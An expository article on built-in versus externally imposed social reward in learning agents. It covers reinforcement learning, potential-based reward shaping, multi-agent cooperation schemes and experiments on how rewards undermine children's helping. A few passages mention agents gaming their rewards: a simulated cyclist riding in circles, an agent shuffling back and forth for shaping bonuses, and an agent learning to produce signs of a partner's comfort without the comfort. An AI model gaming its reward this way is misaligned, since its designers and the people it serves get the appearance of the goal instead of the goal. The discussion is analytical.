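# Built-in and externally imposed social motivation in learning agents

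## What makes a social motive intrinsic or external

A learning agent is a living or artificial system that changes its behavior based on experience. Most learning agents act among others, so it matters whether they share, cooperate and help. Two kinds of reward can lead to this behavior. External social reward comes from another party who can withhold it, as when parents praise a child or human raters score a chatbot's answers. With built-in social reward, the agent's own machinery, whether evolved or designed, computes the reward from what others feel, do or think. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied both kinds, often calling them "extrinsic" and "intrinsic", but they have used those two words for several different contrasts, so a motive can be intrinsic in one sense and not in another.

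### How reward drives learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, with a numerical score as its guide. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the standard formal picture. There is a set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself, and a set of actions. At each time step the agent takes an action and receives two things in return: a new state, whose probability depends on the old state and the action, and a number, the reward. The agent's goal is to make its total expected reward as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less:

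return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose a simulated agent holds one unit of food, and eating it brings an immediate reward of 1. If the agent gives the food to a neighbour instead, it gets nothing now, but two steps later the neighbour gives back food worth 2. The agent's calculation multiplies that later reward by γ², where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and does not include the neighbour's hunger. With γ at 0.9, the gift is worth 2 × 0.81 = 1.62, so the agent does better to share. With γ at 0.6, it is worth 0.72, so the agent does better to eat.

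The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing actions. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state or action. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action available afterwards. This recursion lets the agent credit early actions for later rewards. For example, a backgammon program can learn to treat an early move as good because such moves tend to end in a win. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals secondary reward. An animal will work for a sound that has regularly come before food.

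An agent learns its value function but does not normally learn its reward function, the rule that produces its rewards. In an artificial agent, this rule is typically code that a designer writes. One line might add 1 for each unit of food the agent eats. Another might add 0.5 whenever the neighbour eats, which would build in a social reward. The learning algorithm treats the rewards from both lines identically. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) takes as the starting point for any computational treatment of motivation that the same learning process applies whatever the source of the reward. *On what motivates us* (Morris, Grehl and colleagues, 2022), a review of the psychology, likewise describes intrinsically and extrinsically motivated behaviour as computationally similar, since both aim at more reward and less punishment.

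### From a smile to a reward

Barto argues that the agent in reinforcement learning diagrams corresponds only to the part of an animal that learns from reward. Everything else, including much of the animal's own nervous system, belongs to that part's environment, and so does the "critic", the component that turns states into reward signals. Because textbook diagrams show reward arriving from the environment, readers who take the agent to be the whole animal can wrongly conclude that reward comes from the outside world. Barto relies on the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's distinction between rewards, which are objects or events that bring an animal back for more, and reward signals, which neurons produce. A pat on the head or a word of praise is an event in the world, but the signal it triggers arises inside the organism, as every reward signal does.

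By itself, a parent's smile is a sensory observation like any other. A child can infer from it that the parent is in a good mood without becoming more likely to repeat what came before. The smile reinforces behavior only if something in the child evaluates it as rewarding. Evolution may have supplied an evaluator that responds to friendly faces. Or the child may have learned that smiles come before food and warmth, in which case the smile is a secondary reward that depends on the evaluators for hunger and cold. Either way, the reward depends on evaluators that the parent did not install, so social reward in animals requires some form of built-in reward.

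Barto's argument cannot show how much of that machinery is specifically social, because it concerns the correct reading of a diagram and includes no measurements of brains. A behavioural test that psychologists have applied to curiosity could provide some evidence. A secondary reward stops motivating behaviour unless the primary reward it predicts sometimes follows, but the chance to explore remains motivating without any such pairing. This is partly why most psychologists came to regard exploration as rewarding in its own right. If approval also kept motivating a child when no food or comfort ever followed, that would be a reason to think the evaluator that makes approval rewarding is innate.

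A machine's social reward, unlike a child's, can be entirely external. When a person presses a thumbs-up button, a program can record a 1 and pass it straight to the learning algorithm. The agent needs no camera, no concept of a person and no disposition to find approval rewarding. There is still an evaluator, but it consists of the rater's judgement and the line of code that turns the button press into a number, both of which are outside the agent.

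### The senses of "intrinsic"

The term goes back, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, recount, to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow on rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without payment of any kind. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, gave the definition that most later authors quote: an intrinsically motivated person does something "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". Extrinsic motivation covers everything a person does for the sake of a further outcome. It need not involve coercion, and Ryan and Deci argue that it ranges from control by others to genuine self-regulation. (Whether outside rewards weaken intrinsic motives is a question with a large experimental literature of its own.)

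That definition doesn't depend on whether a motive is inside or outside the agent. Oudeyer and Kaplan write in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* that "intrinsic is not a synonym of internal", and complain that roboticists had been confusing the two. In their example, a child who does her homework to escape punishment has a motive that is external and extrinsic. If she does it to get a job she wants when she grows up, her motive is internal but still extrinsic, because the homework is a means to the job. She is intrinsically motivated only if she does it because she enjoys the mathematics. The same child may have all of these motives at once.

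Computer scientists needed a quantity they could calculate, and most chose measures based on information. An agent may earn reward for surprise (the gap between what it predicted and what happened), for novelty, or for gains in skill. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) works through another example, empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choice of action can influence the next state. Empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, in the middle of a grid where four moves lead reliably to four different squares, and zero where every move leads to the same place. Designers commonly add an intrinsic reward of this kind to the task reward, with weights that set the balance: r = α·r_int + β·r_ext.

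Bodily needs are hard to classify in this scheme. A robot can monitor its battery and earn reward when the charge returns to the proper level, much as eating relieves hunger. Although the reward comes from inside the robot, Aubret and colleagues classify hunger as internal but extrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan also exclude it, because they define an intrinsic reward as one that depends only on the mathematical structure of the agent's inputs, not on what they mean. A reward for surprise fits this definition because any input can be surprising, but a reward for a full battery does not, because the designer had to know which input was the battery.

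Definitions of intrinsic motivation disagree about whether a social motive, such as a reward that rises with a partner's comfort, is intrinsic. Under Ryan and Deci's definition it could be either, because helping may be satisfying in itself, but the partner's comfort is also a consequence separable from the act. Under Oudeyer and Kaplan's test it is not intrinsic, because somebody had to specify which input signifies comfort. Belikov counts a reward as intrinsic when it depends only on what the agent observes in its lifetime, and not on hidden properties of the environment. The motive therefore qualifies if the agent judges comfort from the partner's face, but not if a simulator gives it the partner's true internal state. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the engineering usage, in which extrinsic reward relates directly to the task objective, so a nursing robot's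 concern for comfort would be extrinsic because comfort is its job. *Learning autonomy in two or three steps* reports Gianluca Baldassarre's definition, in which extrinsic motives respond to needs in the agent's own body and intrinsic motives respond to knowledge and skill in its own brain. The motive fits neither category, because a partner's comfort is in neither the agent's body nor its brain.

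That last result supports the argument of the roboticist Frank Förster that research on intrinsic motivation, in both psychology and machine learning, has overlooked social motives. Förster makes this argument in *Social Motivations* (2025), a two-page workshop abstract that its author calls a provocation. By social motives Förster means whatever makes company and joint action rewarding in themselves, apart from any goal the participants brought with them. Candidates include the hormone oxytocin, emotions such as love and trust, and empathy. As evidence that such motives exist, Förster cites experiments by Priyanka Carr and Gregory Walton, in which mere cues of working with others, even people who were not in the room, increased participants' interest in a hard task and their enjoyment of it. Förster's explanation for the oversight is that surprise, novelty and skill all direct an agent towards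 learning something, whereas social motives seem to serve to start and sustain joint engagement. Förster offers no formula for such a motive and leaves open what one would look like.

Förster's complaint is partly right. Khan, Kasmarik and Barlow (2018) had already found, in *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, that researchers seldom extended computational models of motivation to social settings. Barto's chapter explicitly leaves social motivation out. Ryan and Deci's self-determination theory includes relatedness as a basic need, alongside autonomy and competence, but when Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) set out to connect the theory with computational models, they covered only competence. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a survey of robots that interact with people, found much attention to the robots' own internal needs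 but only one system with an intrinsic reward for social events, which was based on the error in predicting them. The complaint is too sweeping, however, for research on agents that learn together, where researchers have written rewards for fairness and for influence over others and have sometimes called them intrinsic.

### Four questions in place of one

Singh and colleagues conclude that no hard and fast computational feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward, and they propose a continuum based on how directly the rewarded behaviour serves evolutionary success. For social motives, four questions about a reward are more useful than a single label: where it is computed, what inputs the computation uses, who can withdraw the reward, and whether the behaviour lasts after that. The answers vary independently. The table gives them for a child whose parents praise sharing, a chatbot that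 learns from human ratings, and an agent whose reward function contains a term for a partner's comfort.

| | Child and praise | Chatbot and ratings | Agent and partner's comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the computation take place? | In the child's brain | In the developer's training software | In the agent's own program |
| What does it read? | The parents' words and faces | The text of the conversation, or a rater's score for it | The partner's state, or visible signs of it |
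| Who can withdraw the reward? | The parents | The developer | The designer; the partner only by hiding its comfort |
| Does the behaviour last? | It depends on what the child has learned | Yes, until further training | Yes, while the term stays in place |

When parents praise a child for giving a playmate a toy, the reward signal is as internal as hunger, but the praise is an external social reward because the parents control when the signal occurs. It also matters that the signal responds to the parents rather than to the playmate. The child may also enjoy the playmate's delight, in which case two rewards with different answers to the four questions support the same act.

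A chatbot's developers usually collect ratings from people and train a second network, a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores new answers during training. Its input is text, so whether the advice in an answer later helped the user affects the score only to the extent that a rater could tell. Raters can withhold a good score, but the developer decides whether to use the scores and normally stops using them when training ends, after which the chatbot goes on behaving much as before.

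Good behaviour that persists after its reward stops is weak evidence about motives. Suppose a child's estimate of the value of sharing is 1, entirely because of praise, and each new experience moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the actual reward. If the praise stops and nothing else rewards sharing, the estimate falls to 0.9 after one unpraised act and to about 0.12 after twenty. If the learning rate is zero, it stays at 1. Likewise, a chatbot whose developer has fixed its parameters keeps behaving well after the ratings end because it no longer learns from reward. A child who keeps learning and still shares after the praise ends is a more interesting case, because something must have replaced the praise. Psychologists call one such process internalisation, in which a standard that others once enforced comes to guide the child when they are absent.

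The agent with a comfort term does not need anyone to watch or approve. Its partner cannot use the reward to bargain, as a parent can use praise. But if the term measures only visible signs of comfort, a partner who hides discomfort will mislead it, and the agent may learn to produce the signs without the comfort. The designer has more control than the partner and can delete the term. If the agent is still learning, deletion has the same effect as the parents' silence in the calculation above, and the agent's estimate of the value of helping declines at the same rate unless helping is rewarded in some other way.

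## When reward from others only shapes behaviour

People who say that praise merely "shapes" behaviour may mean one of three things. The psychologist B. F. Skinner used the word for a training method in which the trainer rewards closer and closer approximations to a desired act. In reinforcement learning, shaping means adding rewards to a task so that an agent learns it faster. One form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Sceptics about praise mean that it changes what an agent does but not what the agent cares about. A reward can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. For example, ordinary praise is almost never potential-based shaping, but it may still change only what an agent does, as the sceptics claim.

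### Skinner's method and the sceptical claim

Suppose a trainer wants a pigeon to peck a dot on a screen. The bird may never do so on its own, which would leave the trainer nothing to reward. The trainer therefore starts by giving food whenever the bird turns towards the screen. Once it turns often, only a step towards the screen earns food, then only a peck anywhere on the screen, and finally only a peck on the dot. Skinner wrote in *Science and Human Behavior* (Chapter 6) that conditioning "shapes behavior as a sculptor shapes a lump of clay". The finished act may look entirely new, but an observer can trace it back to the bird's original behaviour through steps as small as one likes.

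Parents do something similar when they first praise a toddler for letting go of a toy and later only for handing it to someone. The method leaves open whether the toddler comes to care about the other child, and Skinner would probably have rejected the question. Vargas (2004), in *Contingencies over B. F. Skinner's Discovery of Contingencies*, credits Skinner with discovering that what followed an act, rather than what preceded it, determined what his rats did, and describes the resulting science as one without "hypothesized inner agencies". The claim that reward only shapes behaviour depends on there being something inner, because it contrasts behaviour, which has changed, with something else that has not.

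Whether reward from others shapes only behaviour, and not what an agent cares about, depends on what "caring" means. If an agent cares about whatever its reward function rewards, the claim is true of most learners but not very interesting, because praise does not normally change the reward function. If it cares about whatever its value function rates highly, the claim is false, because a child who has often been praised for sharing comes to expect reward from sharing. The claim is more interesting as a prediction about what an agent will do when the act that earns praise is not the one that helps the other person. A child might have to choose between comforting a playmate where no adult can see and doing the playmate a showy, useless favour in front of a parent. If praise has taught the child only how to earn praise, the child will choose the favour.

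### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The technical idea of shaping arose because an agent that earns reward only at the end of a long task may wander for a very long time before it finds any. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported that a simulated cyclist, rewarded for riding towards a goal but not punished for riding away, learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

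Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use a short row of states to show how rewarding progress towards a goal can keep an agent from reaching it. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the far end gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. An agent that does not discount later rewards then earns more by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

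Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such bugs. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards each move by the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves, s′ is the state it enters, and γ is the discount factor. If the states in Klassen's row have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still adds an extra 3 to the reward, but a step back now subtracts an extra 3. The shuffle therefore loses 2, as it did without the bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that, for any choice of Φ, the same policies are best with or without F added to the task's own reward.

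The proof is a matter of adding up. An agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects these shaping rewards, each discounted according to when it arrives:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), which the second cancels. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. The agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Klassen also gives a proof using action values, in which every action available in a state s loses exactly Φ(s). This holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

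Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the total shaping reward after T steps as γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). They compare it to the energy needed to climb a hill, which depends on the heights of the two end points and not on the path between them. In an endless task, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that stops after T steps, the term remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. Designers can prevent this by giving every final state a potential of zero.

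Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Potential-based rewards are the only added rewards that preserve the best policies whatever the environment's transition dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. Jenner and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that the potential form is still the only option when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, as long as the agent could have separate actions for reaching the different states that may come next.

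So a designer who wants a guarantee without fully knowing the environment needs the potential form. In a single known task, many other changes are also harmless, such as doubling every reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of harmless changes for each task.

### Praise compared with a potential

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 can either act selfishly, for a return of 1, or enter a state in which it helps a neighbour, for a return of −0.2. A parent might give the agent praise worth 2 to it for helping. Alternatively, a designer might give the helping state a potential of 2 and every other state a potential of 0.

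| | Return from acting selfishly | Return from helping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 1 | −0.2 | Selfish |
| Praise of 2 for helping | 1 | −0.2 + 2 = 1.8 | Help |
| Potential of 2 on the helping state | 1 | −0.2 + 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.2 | Selfish |

Praise makes helping the better choice only while it lasts. When the praise stops, the return from helping is −0.2 again. An agent that learns at the same rate as the child whose praise for sharing stopped will lower its estimate of that return from 1.8 to 0.98 after five unpraised acts. Selfishness then has the higher estimated return, so the agent stops helping.

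With the potential, entering the helping state gives the agent a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. Leaving one step later gives 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2, which is discounted to −1.8 at the time of the original choice and so cancels the bonus. Staying forever also cancels it, because each further step in the helping state gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, and the discounted sum of these losses is also −1.8.

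To praise in this way, a parent would have to give the child 1.8 units of praise for starting to help and take back 2 when the child stopped. Parents let the child keep the praise instead, which makes helping more rewarding than before, so most praise is not shaping in the technical sense. Weak praise may still not change the child's choice. In this example, praise worth 1 would raise the value of helping only to 0.8, which is less than the value of selfishness. But if helping were slightly more rewarding to begin with, the same praise would be enough to change the choice.

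The sceptical claim fits the example much better. The agent's calculation never includes the neighbour's welfare, even while the agent is being praised, and the agent acts selfishly again once the praise stops. The example guarantees this result because it contains no process by which praise could create a lasting concern for the neighbour. Researchers have looked for such a process in an experiment with a caregiver's rewards and in language models trained on human approval.

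Some designers want a social reward that changes the best policy. In *Emerging Social Awareness*, Sequeira, Melo and colleagues (2011) placed two simulated foragers in an environment with limited food. In one version, the agents shared a single food source, and whichever had eaten most recently restarted closer to it, so it could keep eating while the other starved. Each agent received a reward for being full, a small penalty for hunger, and a signal modelled on other people's acceptance. Under this signal, the agent that had eaten most recently gained 1 for holding back while the other ate beside it and lost 1 for trying to eat at the same time. Another signal applied the same standard whether or not the other agent was there. The researchers then searched for the weights on these signals that maximised the two agents' combined total of fullness minus hunger.

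The agents learned to give up some of their own welfare for social acknowledgement, and the population did better as a result. Sequeira and colleagues distinguish this method from reward shaping because it modifies the optimal policy. The signal of acceptance also differs somewhat from praise, because each agent's own program computes it, so the other agent cannot withhold it. By the definitions used here, it is a built-in social reward.

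### Faster learning and the choice of equilibrium

Potential-based rewards cannot change which policy is best, but they can help an agent find it sooner. Wiewiora (2003) explains how in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* by comparing two agents that keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from taking each action in each state. One agent receives potential-based rewards. The other does not, but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to its Q-values for each state s. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, as they do under almost all the usual methods.

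A potential therefore works like advice given before learning starts. In the helping example, the advice is that the helping state is worth 2. The agent at first seeks out that state because of this belief, then corrects the belief through experience. Ordinary praise is a continuing reward, and experience confirms its value for as long as someone keeps giving it.

Good advice can greatly shorten learning. Klassen notes that if the potential of each state equals the most reward an agent can expect from there, the shaped values are all zero and learning becomes easy. A designer who knew those values would have little need for a learning agent, so in practice designers approximate them. In one of the grid worlds that Ng and colleagues used, each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by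 0.8, which roughly estimates the penalty for the remaining moves. Bad advice can slow learning, and Wiewiora warns that when initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

Skinner's trainer changes the standard over time, so a turn of the head that earned food on Monday earns nothing on Tuesday. The original theorem doesn't cover this because it assumes fixed potentials. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time, so a changing standard need not change the best policy. The food itself could still change it, because the trainer never takes the food back.

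When several agents learn together, there may be no single best policy, because the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based rewards do not change a game's Nash equilibria, however many agents receive them. The potential terms cancel for each agent just as they do for a single agent.

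A game can have several equilibria, however, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two agents in a coordination game. The first agent could choose a safe outcome worth 9, or a risky state in which both agents earned 10 if their next actions matched and lost 10 if they did not. Without shaping, the agents settled on the outcome worth 10 in 72% of runs. With a potential that favoured matching, they did so in every run. With a potential that favoured mismatching, they never did, and settled on the safe outcome instead. Mismatching is not an equilibrium, so they did not learn to do it. They learned to mismatch only when the researchers gave them a bonus of 30 for reaching the mismatched state and took nothing back.

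*Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) applied the idea to cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the paper's version, each player earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 4 and the cooperator earned 0. The players met for 40,000 rounds and remembered both players' choices from the previous round. The paper took its potentials from a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates whenever both players made the same choice last time. When both players follow Pavlov in this game, neither can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation was already an equilibrium.

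A shaped learner paired with an ordinary one did better than an ordinary learner mainly in bad runs. Its average reward at the 25th percentile was 2.25, compared with 1.51 for the ordinary learner, while the medians were almost equal at about 2.8. Success also depended on how quickly the partner learned.

Against a partner that always cooperated, learners with and without shaping both earned a median of about 3.97 per round. Cooperating would have earned them 3, so they must have defected almost all the time. Shaping had made mutual cooperation easier to reach with a partner who would respond to defection, but it hadn't made the learner reluctant to exploit one who wouldn't. This is a clear example of the sceptical claim, and the theorem predicts it, because the best policy against an unconditional cooperator is the same with or without shaping.

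### Agents that reward one another

Potential-based shaping cannot make cooperation worthwhile in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and shaping leaves it in place. The same problem arises in other social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Making cooperation worthwhile requires changing the payoffs, which the agents themselves may be able to do.

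In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Jiachen Yang and colleagues train agents to give rewards to one another. They chose this over training every agent on a single group reward, which self-interested parties might not accept and which does not scale easily to large populations. Each agent adjusts the rewards it gives according to how the recipient's behaviour changes and how that change affects the giver's own return. The giver rewards behaviour that benefits it, much as an employer does with a bonus scheme, and the recipient does not need to care about the giver.

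Methods that influence other learners in this way often require knowledge of how those learners update their policies, which an agent would not normally have. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) avoided this requirement in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* by building agents called Reciprocators, which have an intrinsic reward for returning influence in kind. When another agent's action raises a Reciprocator's return, the Reciprocator acts to raise that agent's return, and when the action is harmful, it acts to lower that agent's return. The other agent gradually learns that helping the Reciprocator raises its own return. Zhou and colleagues found that Reciprocators promoted cooperation in social dilemmas that unfold over many steps, with all the agents learning at once. The method combines built-in and external motivation, because one agent's intrinsic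 reward leads it to change the rewards another agent receives.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose a simpler arrangement in which agents settle the terms once, before play begins. Each agent commits itself to hand over a fixed share of whatever it earns. Suppose there are n players, each keeps a proportion s of its reward, and each divides the rest equally among the others. Player i then receives

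r′ᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other players' rewards)

Willis and colleagues ask how much of their earnings players can keep while cooperation remains the best choice whatever anyone else does. Their two-player Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the one Babes and colleagues used. A player gains 1 by defecting and keeps a share s of it. By cooperating, it gives its partner 3 and gets back a share of 1 − s. These amounts are equal when s = 3(1 − s), or s = 3/4. If both players keep slightly less than three quarters of their earnings, each does better to cooperate. In two related games, Chicken and Stag Hunt, the limit is two thirds.

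With more players, the share of reward that each can keep depends on who affects whom. If a cooperator's gift of 3 is spread evenly over everyone else, each of n players can keep 3/(n + 2) of its reward. That is 60% for three players and about 3% for a hundred, who therefore pool almost everything. But if the players form a ring in which each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, each can keep 75% however large the ring is, because it needs to share reward only with the player whose cooperation it depends on.

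To find such arrangements in general, Willis and colleagues let each player promise a different share of its reward to every other player, then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to maximise the smallest share any player keeps. In an irregular three-player game, each player could keep 36% under equal sharing and 49% with tailored transfers. Each extra player roughly triples the computing time, and 17 players took 86 seconds on a laptop.

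These results concern the payoffs of games and predict how rational players behave. Willis and colleagues did not train learning agents under the contracts. The players also need a currency that they all value equally and a way to make promises binding. Even then, some may refuse to sign. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate can defect and earn 4, so has no reason to accept a contract under which both cooperate and earn 3. Willis and colleagues also point out that cooperation can harm outsiders, as when firms collude.

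Willis and colleagues nevertheless regard transfers of reward between agents as an improvement on built-in prosocial rewards. Researchers have often got agents to cooperate by adding a reward for the group's success or a penalty for inequality. Willis and colleagues call this reward shaping, a term they use for any added reward, and object that it often "does not explain where the additional rewards come from". It relies on what they call an innate disposition of the agents, which a self-interested agent might have no reason to adopt. Transfers use only rewards that the game already provides.

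The complaint is strong when the agents belong to different owners. A firm has little reason to make its trading program care about rival programs if doing so lowers the firm's profits. When one designer builds all the agents, though, the additional reward doesn't have to be taken from another agent. A line of code can add 0.5 to one agent's reward whenever a neighbour eats, without reducing anyone else's. The proposal is also incomplete, since it assumes binding agreements but leaves open how to enforce them. Willis and colleagues suggest reputation, the courts or self-executing computer contracts, any of which would require institutions that the game does not contain.

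A reward transfer can also closely resemble a social motive. Under the contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's reward is about three quarters of its own earnings plus a quarter of its partner's. A designer could write the same formula into an agent as a built-in concern for its partner. But the player under contract values its partner's earnings only because it receives a share of them. It would gain if it could stop making its own payments and still receive its partner's.

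## What outside rewards do to people's own motives

Paying the simulated agents described so far changes their behavior but not their reward functions. In people, payment can also weaken a motive they already had. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. Someone who enjoys an activity and then does it for an expected reward may, once the reward stops, do it less than someone who was never rewarded. The comparison with an unrewarded person is essential, because a worker who goes home when the wages stop shows only that the wages were an incentive to work.

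Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett gave the best-known demonstration that a reward can weaken interest in an activity, in a 1973 nursery-school study. They chose three- to five-year-olds who had shown the most interest in drawing with felt-tip markers during free play. Each child then drew pictures for an experimenter, who promised some of them a "Good Player" certificate beforehand, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, the teachers put the markers out in the classroom again. The certificate reduced drawing only when it had been promised. Children who had drawn for the promised certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for those who got no certificate and 18% for those who got one as a surprise.

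### What the pooled experiments agree on

In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments on how rewards affect motivation. They measured each effect as the difference between the averages of the rewarded and unrewarded groups, in standard deviations. The effect on the time people chose to spend on the activity afterwards was −0.40 when the reward was for taking part, −0.36 when it was for finishing and −0.28 when it was for doing well. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.40 puts the average rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of the unrewarded group. Unexpected rewards made almost no difference. Praise and other positive feedback increased the time people spent, with an effect of +0.33. Tangible rewards reduced motivation more in children than in college students, and praise increased it less.

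Judy Cameron and W. David Pierce had drawn a different conclusion from much the same literature. Their 1994 meta-analysis of roughly a hundred studies found no general loss of motivation. *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Cameron and Pierce, 1996) defended the analysis against critics and maintained that rewards do harm only under "a highly restricted set of conditions" that teachers and employers can easily avoid. Under those conditions, the reward is tangible, people expect it, and they get it just for doing the task, no matter how well they do it.

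Deci's group objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, which hides the effect because people can't lose interest in a task that never interested them. In 2001 Cameron's group separated the two in a further meta-analysis. They found that rewards raised motivation for dull tasks but still lowered it for interesting ones when the rewards were tangible, expected and only loosely tied to performance. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) responded to an early outline of this work in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, saying that it seemed to contain the same types of errors as its predecessors.

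The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both find that praise tends to increase people's own motivation and that a promised prize for merely doing something enjoyable tends to reduce it. They disagree about rewards for doing well, and about how often the harmful conditions arise outside the laboratory. The experiments are a poor guide to how often these conditions arise because, as *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out, virtually all of them measure persistence at simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing. The harmful effect also does not appear in every population. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a review of reinforcement and autism, cites an analysis of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities in which the average effect did not differ from zero.

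### Rewarding a toddler for helping

Rewards might undermine a child's willingness to help more or less easily than an interest in drawing, which is not a social motive. Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, tested how rewards affect helping in 36 German toddlers. An experimenter sat at a desk, dropped a pen or a paper ball, and reached for it without success. In one group, a child who handed the object back was told "For this, you get a cube" and given a toy cube, which the child could drop into a machine that jingled. In the second group, the experimenter thanked and praised the child. In the third, the experimenter took the object without a word. Once a child had helped five times, the rewards and praise stopped. The child then had nine more chances to help, now with a musical toy in the far corner of the room to make helping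 less convenient.

Toddlers whose help had been met with silence helped on 89% of these later trials, and those who had received praise helped on 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who had received cubes helped on 53%. These percentages are rough because each group had only twelve children. The toddlers given cubes mostly helped less often rather than stopping altogether, and ten of the twelve still helped at least once. The sample also left out children who had not helped five times to begin with, and Warneken and Tomasello acknowledge that a reward might benefit children who are shy or less inclined to help. Among children who already helped freely, the cubes had no visible benefit, since all three groups took about six trials to reach five acts of help.

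Similar results exist for older children. Warneken and Tomasello cite a 1989 experiment by Richard Fabes and colleagues in which rewards reduced later helping among 6- to 12-year-olds. In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (2016), Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello gave 96 children a material reward, praise or a neutral response for sharing equally. They then measured whether the children would give up some of their own share to even out an unfair division. Children who had received the material reward were less willing to do so after working with a partner, after a windfall, and when they alone decided the split. Ulber and colleagues report that retaliation against a partner who had become stingy did not explain the effect.

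A direct replication with four-year-olds, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), found that no rewarded child stopped helping in the test phase. This is weak evidence on whether the original effect replicates, because that effect was on how often children helped, and stopping altogether was rare in the original experiment too.

Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson reported in 2008 that offering Swedish adults a small payment to become blood donors almost halved the number of women willing to do so, but made no difference among men. When the women could give the money to charity, the offer no longer reduced the number willing to donate.

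None of these experiments identifies the motive that the reward weakened. Warneken and Tomasello conclude that toddlers have an intrinsic motive to help, and they have good evidence that the toddlers had some motive that did not depend on cubes. That motive could be concern for the woman at the desk, or the fun of fetching things or of finishing what someone else has started. A reward could undermine any of these, just as it undermined the motive to draw.

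### Why payment might weaken a motive

Deci and Ryan attribute the effect to a loss of autonomy. In their cognitive evaluation theory, intrinsic motivation depends on feeling competent and on feeling that one's actions are one's own. A promised payment feels like control, so it damages the sense of choice. Praise mostly carries information about competence, so it helps unless the speaker uses it to pressure people. The theory fits the pooled results well, but almost any outcome can be explained afterwards by saying the reward felt controlling or informative. To test the theory, an experimenter needs to measure how the reward felt independently of its effect on motivation.

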